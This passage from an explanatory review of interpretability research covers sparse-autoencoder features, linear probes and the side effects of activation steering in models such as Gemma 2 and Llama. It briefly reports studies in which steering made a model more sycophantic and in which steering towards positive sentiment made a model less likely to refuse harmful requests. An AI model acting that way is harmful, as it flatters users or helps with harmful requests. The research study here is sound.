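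For the SSAEs, however, the perfect R² probably follows from the linearity of the probes. The SSAEs steer the final layer, which is also where the probes read the result. If both use the same activation, steering adds two vectors to it, and a linear probe's score for a sum of vectors is the sum of its scores for each. No part of the language model then lies between the edit and the measurement, so no interaction could appear. The middle-layer SAEs are a real test, because half of the network could have produced interactions and mostly did not.

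Even that result may not extend to more complicated behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published SAE features and measured its answers to 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features improved predictions of how the combinations ranked, raising the rank score from 0.59 to 0.78. That study combined up to 16 features rather than two, and measured the model's answers rather than a linear reading of one layer. Either difference could explain why interactions mattered.

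### Can a probe measure side effects?

All the results in the steering table depend on the final-layer probes. Mueller and colleagues chose the final layer because it is closer to the model's likely output than the middle layer. They also checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. They take this as evidence that the side effects do not come from the probes.

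The check can miss a probe that mixes two concepts, because accuracy depends only on which value has the highest score. Suppose a tense probe has the score 5t + 2s, where t is 1 for past and −1 for present, and s is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. The sign of the score always matches t, so the probe classifies tense perfectly. In balanced sentences, its answers predict sentiment no better than chance. But changing a sentence from negative to positive raises the tense score by 4, and the steering test would record this as a side effect on tense. Training on balanced data makes such a mixture less likely but doesn't rule it out, as Kumar and colleagues showed with their max-margin example. A more direct check would be to edit the sentiment of sentences and measure how far the tense score moves, as Klein did with biographies.

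Steering also produces activations unlike any the probes were trained on, because it sets a feature to five times its usual maximum. A probe's reading may then have little to do with what the model writes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which a model was steered towards sycophancy, and the internal reading became negative at the steering strength where a judge model rated the text most sycophantic.

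Probes can also miss side effects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used data for which the correct result of changing a concept was known. A classifier recognised the concept's new value every time, however strongly the concept depended on the rest of the data, while the squared error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206. The four probes can likewise detect damage only to their own concepts, so the final-layer readings could miss side effects on, say, formality or factual accuracy.

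### Different layers and narrow sentences

The researchers used the final layer for SSAEs and the middle layer for everything else, which they acknowledge makes the comparison less clean. They kept this arrangement because the other SAEs did worse on the final layer in pilot experiments.

The difference matters more for steering than for MCC. Later layers can erase a change made in the middle of the network. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer had a visible effect at that layer, but the effect disappeared within a few layers, while steering a range of layers affected the output. An edit to the final layer has no later layers to pass through. If the SSAE and the probes share the same activation, the SSAE's selectivity measures only how its directions overlap with the probes' weights. The score of 0.62 is therefore poor evidence that SSAEs steer a model's behaviour more selectively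 than other SAEs.

Mueller and colleagues also list the narrow range of sentences, the small number of concepts and the lack of continuous concepts as limitations. The grammar produces short sentences from a limited vocabulary, and many of its phrases express two concepts at once. "The evil sorcerer" is both fantasy and negative, so a feature for this phrase would carry information about both domain and sentiment, even if the two are uncorrelated across the dataset. Natural text can be negative about a fantasy story in many more ways. That variety might make features for the general concepts easier to learn, or it might only add more features for particular phrases.

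The researchers defend the simple design by saying they meant it to show when and why steering fails, while larger benchmarks such as AxBench can measure how often it fails. This is reasonable, because if features have side effects on four clearly labelled concepts, there is little reason to assume they have none on concepts that are harder to label. But the average selectivity of 0.25 is not a reliable estimate for SAE features in general.

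### Side effects that belong to the model

The hardest objection to answer is that a side effect may reflect an association the model itself uses. For example, the later layers may compute sentiment partly from the domain, with scientific findings counting as positive. Even a perfectly chosen science feature would then raise positive sentiment.

Mueller and colleagues think the featurizers are the more likely cause, since probes can separate all four concepts. But this only shows that the concepts can be read separately. Tense and sentiment could also be read separately in the earlier example with the output scores 2t and 2s + t, yet raising tense still raised sentiment.

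Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found side effects that look like associations of this kind. They studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in Google's Gemma 3 models. For each scale, they averaged the differences between the input vectors of ten pairs of opposite words. They then moved another word's vector along one scale and asked the model to place that word on the other scales. In their illustration, moving "winter" towards beautiful also makes the model rate it as kinder.

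Such effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions, reaching about ten percentage points for the most similar pairs in the smallest model. The similarities also had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely the same scales were related in a survey of American respondents. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that makes directions less similar, agreement between the model's word vectors and the human ratings fell by about 20%, so at least part of the similarity between directions carries meaning.

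Associations in word vectors don't tell us much about larger behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along difference-in-means directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal. A judge model then scored the generated text on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours had a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. So side effects are not just an artefact of SAEs or of reading activations with probes.

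Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. It could not have explained all the variation, because similarity is the same in both directions and the side effects often differed. Steering towards thoroughness made one model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues could partly predict the side effects without steering. Using ordinary text, they learned a linear map W from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later, and trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour there. The predicted effect of direction vᵢ on behaviour j is

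(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. This suggests that some side effects follow from how the model normally processes its activations. But the method takes the steering direction as given, so it can't show whether a cleaner direction exists.

Another of their results suggests that the directions themselves contribute to the side effects. A single pattern, how elaborate the answers were, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects, while the strongest pattern among the same behaviours in unsteered text accounted for only about 9–10%. These figures should be closer if side effects only reflected how behaviours occur together in the model's ordinary output. The prompts used to compute the directions may have differed in how elaborate an answer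 they called for, which would add the same unwanted component to many directions.

Joshi and colleagues report that a penalty favouring orthogonal features reduced interference between features during steering. This suggests that some side effects do not come from associations in the model. They also warn against inferring too much from successful steering, which shows that a direction can be used to control a concept but not that the model has a separate internal variable for it.

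One could distinguish the two explanations in the grammar experiment by training a direction to change tense without changing voice, sentiment or domain, then comparing its side effects with those of the best SAE feature. Multi-task DAS used this kind of training for facts about cities and avoided most of the side effects of ordinary DAS, but it still could not fully separate country from language.

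## Features that detect a concept and features that change the output

Poor selectivity might also occur simply because researchers are steering the wrong features. They usually choose a feature because it is active when the concept is present in the input. This shows what the feature detects, but not how changing it affects the output.

### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives each feature one score for detecting words and another for producing them. Both scores use a list of tokens, ℓ, found with the logit lens. A language model's last step converts the final activation into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step directly to the feature's decoder direction, and ℓ contains the 20 tokens with the highest scores.

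For the input score, the researchers collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the token with the highest activation from each. If T is the set of these tokens,

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and the researchers increase the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the most probable of the 20 tokens. If p is its probability and r is its rank in a vocabulary of |V| tokens,

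P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P after steering − P before steering

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%. In practice, the output score is therefore close to the probability of the best token after steering.

A feature in layer 8 that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

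The researchers scored 100 Gemma Scope features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both steered less precisely. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

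A feature with a low output score can still affect the output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. Deletions in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly. The effect also depended on who had trained the SAEs. With Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96–98% of cases, so other features probably carried the same information. The division into input and output features may therefore look different outside Gemma Scope.

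### Stronger steering is not cleaner steering

To test whether output scores predict good steering, the researchers steered with each feature and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in a continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Using only the later layers already raised the average to about 0.8, so part of the gain comes from avoiding early layers. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score measures the probability of the same 20 tokens.

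AxBench is a more independent test because a judge model rates the text. The table gives steering scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
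| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published scores. Compared with the researchers' own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement came from repeating the test with newly sampled instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered features. The test uses one SAE feature per concept, so rejecting a feature removes its concept from the average, whereas the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept. The output score can identify features that steer well, but a given concept may not have such a feature, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's study.

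Poor feature selection thus explains much of why SAE steering is often weak. However, the output score doesn't establish that steering is selective, because it is based only on the feature's own tokens and, like AxBench's ratings, can miss side effects on other concepts.

The four-concept sentences provide a partial check. When Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes, steering became much stronger but slightly less selective. We would expect this if side effects grow along with the intended effect. For illustration, suppose one feature has an intended effect of 0.5 and side effects totaling 2, while a stronger one has an intended effect of 2 and side effects totaling 8.7. The second feature steers four times as strongly, but its selectivity is 0.23 rather than 0.25.

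This check only approximates a test of the output score, because Mueller and colleagues estimated effects from gradients instead of steering with each feature and observing the tokens. Most of their SAEs were in the middle of the network, where *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found few features with high output scores, so filtering late-layer features might give a different result. Still, the evidence so far suggests that a poor choice of features explains little of the selectivity problem.

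A single well-chosen feature may also not be enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including features that have split off from the same concept. Adding features could help with the low completeness of the four-concept features, but it could also cause more side effects.

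### One feature, many effects

Even a feature with a strong effect may not have the same effect every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many different prompts and compared the results. They used three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. For a prompt c, the effect of feature j is

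Δⱼ(c) = token scores without feature j − token scores with feature j

Both runs use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so reconstruction error does not count as an effect of the feature. Removing the feature subtracts fⱼdⱼ, its value times its decoder direction, so the change at the edited layer points the same way in every prompt. But Δⱼ(c) is a list of scores for the whole vocabulary, computed after all the later layers, and its direction can vary between prompts. To measure consistency, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine similarity of Δⱼ over all pairs of prompts. An average near 1 means the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction in each prompt. If the average is low, they look for other patterns, such as effects that stay within a plane.

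The first analysis covered features that help to change a city's country in the RAVEL test. Across the three SAE types, 10,632 such features were active in enough prompts, but only 25 had effects with a consistent direction. Another 14% of the features in the ReLU SAE, 36% in the Top-K SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE had effects with some other low-dimensional pattern. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns.

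Features that support an operation were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 features active in at least 90% of the prompts for tasks such as copying an earlier word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Only three had a consistent direction. Some of these features still strongly affected accuracy. In one task, the model had to answer with the label the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine features from the Top-K SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. None of the first nine had a consistent direction, which makes sense because the correct answer was a different word each time.

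These results make it harder to say whether two features are separate. The cosine similarity of two decoder directions measures how similar the edits are, but not how similar their effects are after later layers process them. Two features with perpendicular directions might affect the same tokens in some prompts and different tokens in others. A researcher would have to compare their effects prompt by prompt, because an average over prompts could hide the overlap. Hoang and colleagues followed one feature at a time, so we don't know how often this overlap occurs.

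Their measure is also stricter than selectivity requires. A clean past-tense feature should raise the score of "walked" in one sentence and "sang" in another. These two effects are almost perpendicular as vectors of token scores, even though both change only the tense. Mueller and colleagues' probes would record them as the same effect. Inconsistent token effects therefore help explain why steering works better in some prompts than in others, but they are not evidence that steering also changes other concepts.

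### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

If features interfere because their directions overlap, an obvious remedy is to train directions that overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add a penalty to the loss of a Top-K SAE:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ + λ × (sum of (dⱼ · dₖ)² over all pairs of features)

To save computing time, they calculate the penalty on 1,024 randomly chosen features at each training step.

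Their motivation is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that a complex system consists of separate mechanisms, and that changing one neither alters the others nor provides information about them. For an SAE, this means that changing one feature should not change the effects of any other feature.

A short calculation connects this principle to the penalty. Suppose the model measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. Raising feature j by δ then raises the measured value of feature k by δ(dⱼ · dₖ), and the squares of these unwanted changes add up to

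δ² × (sum of (dⱼ · dₖ)² over all other features k)

Miller and colleagues prove a bound on the average output error that shrinks as these overlaps shrink. The bound applies when a linear map of the measured features, followed by the usual conversion into probabilities, gives the output.

However, the overlaps can only get so small. The SAE has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. A classical inequality that the paper cites implies that the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others must average at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27.4, compared with about 28.4 for random directions. The penalty can therefore remove the extra overlap that ordinary training creates, but it can hardly improve on random directions. At this limit, a typical overlap is about 0.02, which is small enough for a threshold to remove if few features are active.

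### What later layers do to orthogonal directions

The proof assumes a linear readout, but a feature in the middle of a language model still has many nonlinear layers ahead of it. Orthogonal directions need not stay separate there. Let an activation have two perpendicular coordinates, t for past tense and s for positive sentiment, each 0 if absent and 1 if present. Suppose the later layers compute

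past-tense score = t

positive-sentiment score = s + 2 × ReLU(t + s − 1)

The ReLU term comes from a neuron that becomes active only when t and s together exceed 1.

| Sentiment at the start | Change to t | Effect on past-tense score | Effect on sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 → 1 | +1 | 0 |
| s = 1 | 0 → 1 | +1 | +2 |
| s = 0 | 0 → 5 | +5 | +8 |

The tense feature is perfectly selective in the first row but not in the second. The third row uses the same text as the first, and the side effect appears only because the edit is stronger. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum could cause a similar side effect in a real model.

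In the earlier linear example, the direction (1, −0.5) cancelled the side effect in every sentence, but no fixed direction can do that here. For example, moving along (1, −0.67) leaves the sentiment score unchanged if s starts at 1, but lowers it by 0.67 if s starts at 0.

Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of two features added up almost perfectly, which makes it less likely that nonlinear interactions cause most of the side effects. It doesn't rule this out, because strong steering can hide an interaction. In the example, raising t and s by 1 separately changes the sentiment score by 0 and 1, but raising both changes it by 3. With increases of 5, the separate effects are 8 and 13, and the joint effect is 23, close to their sum of 21.

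### Swapping names in word problems

Miller and colleagues tested their penalty in a real, nonlinear model. They placed the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, so all information had to pass through the SAE's 20 active features. They trained the SAE on mathematical word problems with one of four penalty strengths, including zero, then froze its decoder directions and fine-tuned the language model to work with the SAE.

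For the main experiment, the researchers found features for 12 male first names and used 30 word problems about a man or boy. Whenever the feature for his name was active, they turned it off and turned on the feature for another name. Ideally, the model would solve the problem in the same way but use the new name. In one unusual case, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer.

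The new name appeared in 62.2% of solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. In the same experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties also made the new name appear more often.

These figures mainly show that the intended change succeeded more often, and the evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original solution reappeared, in the same order, after the swap. This share rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. A comparison of which features were active before and after the swap was similarly mixed. On problems about animals, the share of the original solution that reappeared rose more, from 0.761 to 0.819. But this is a lenient test of isolation, because a person's name normally has no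 influence on the answer to a sum, while tense, sentiment and topic are more closely connected.

The method also has drawbacks. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used only about two thirds as many features as it did without one. Because the researchers fine-tuned the language model around the SAE, the features describe the altered model, not the original. This is acceptable for making a model easier to edit, but not for understanding an existing one. Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison of word vectors with human ratings also suggested that some overlap may be meaningful. Overlapping directions plausibly cause some side effects, but these experiments suggest that reducing the overlap removes only a modest share of those effects.

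### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Directions computed from labelled data can also fail to change the output as intended. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. Braun added the vectors to layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested them on 500 other questions per behaviour. On average the vectors worked, but on about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

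Two properties of the training data predicted which vectors would work. One was how well the two kinds of answer separated along the vector. The other was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector, which is their mean. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and the vector is shorter. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had equal length, the average similarity would be about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. So even a good vector captures only part of how a typical pair differs.

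Braun suggests that many behaviours do not have a single direction that works in every context. Steering may also be unreliable because a behaviour's direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Braun cites earlier work in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. But Braun's own experiments measured only the target behaviour, so they can't show how much overlap contributes.

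Directional agreement would not reveal overlap either. If every training pair also differs in a second concept, the pairs can agree perfectly on a direction that mixes the two. When Braun added instructions or worked examples to the training prompts, agreement rose, but the vectors did not steer more reliably. Agreement probably rose in part because every pair now also differed in the same added text.
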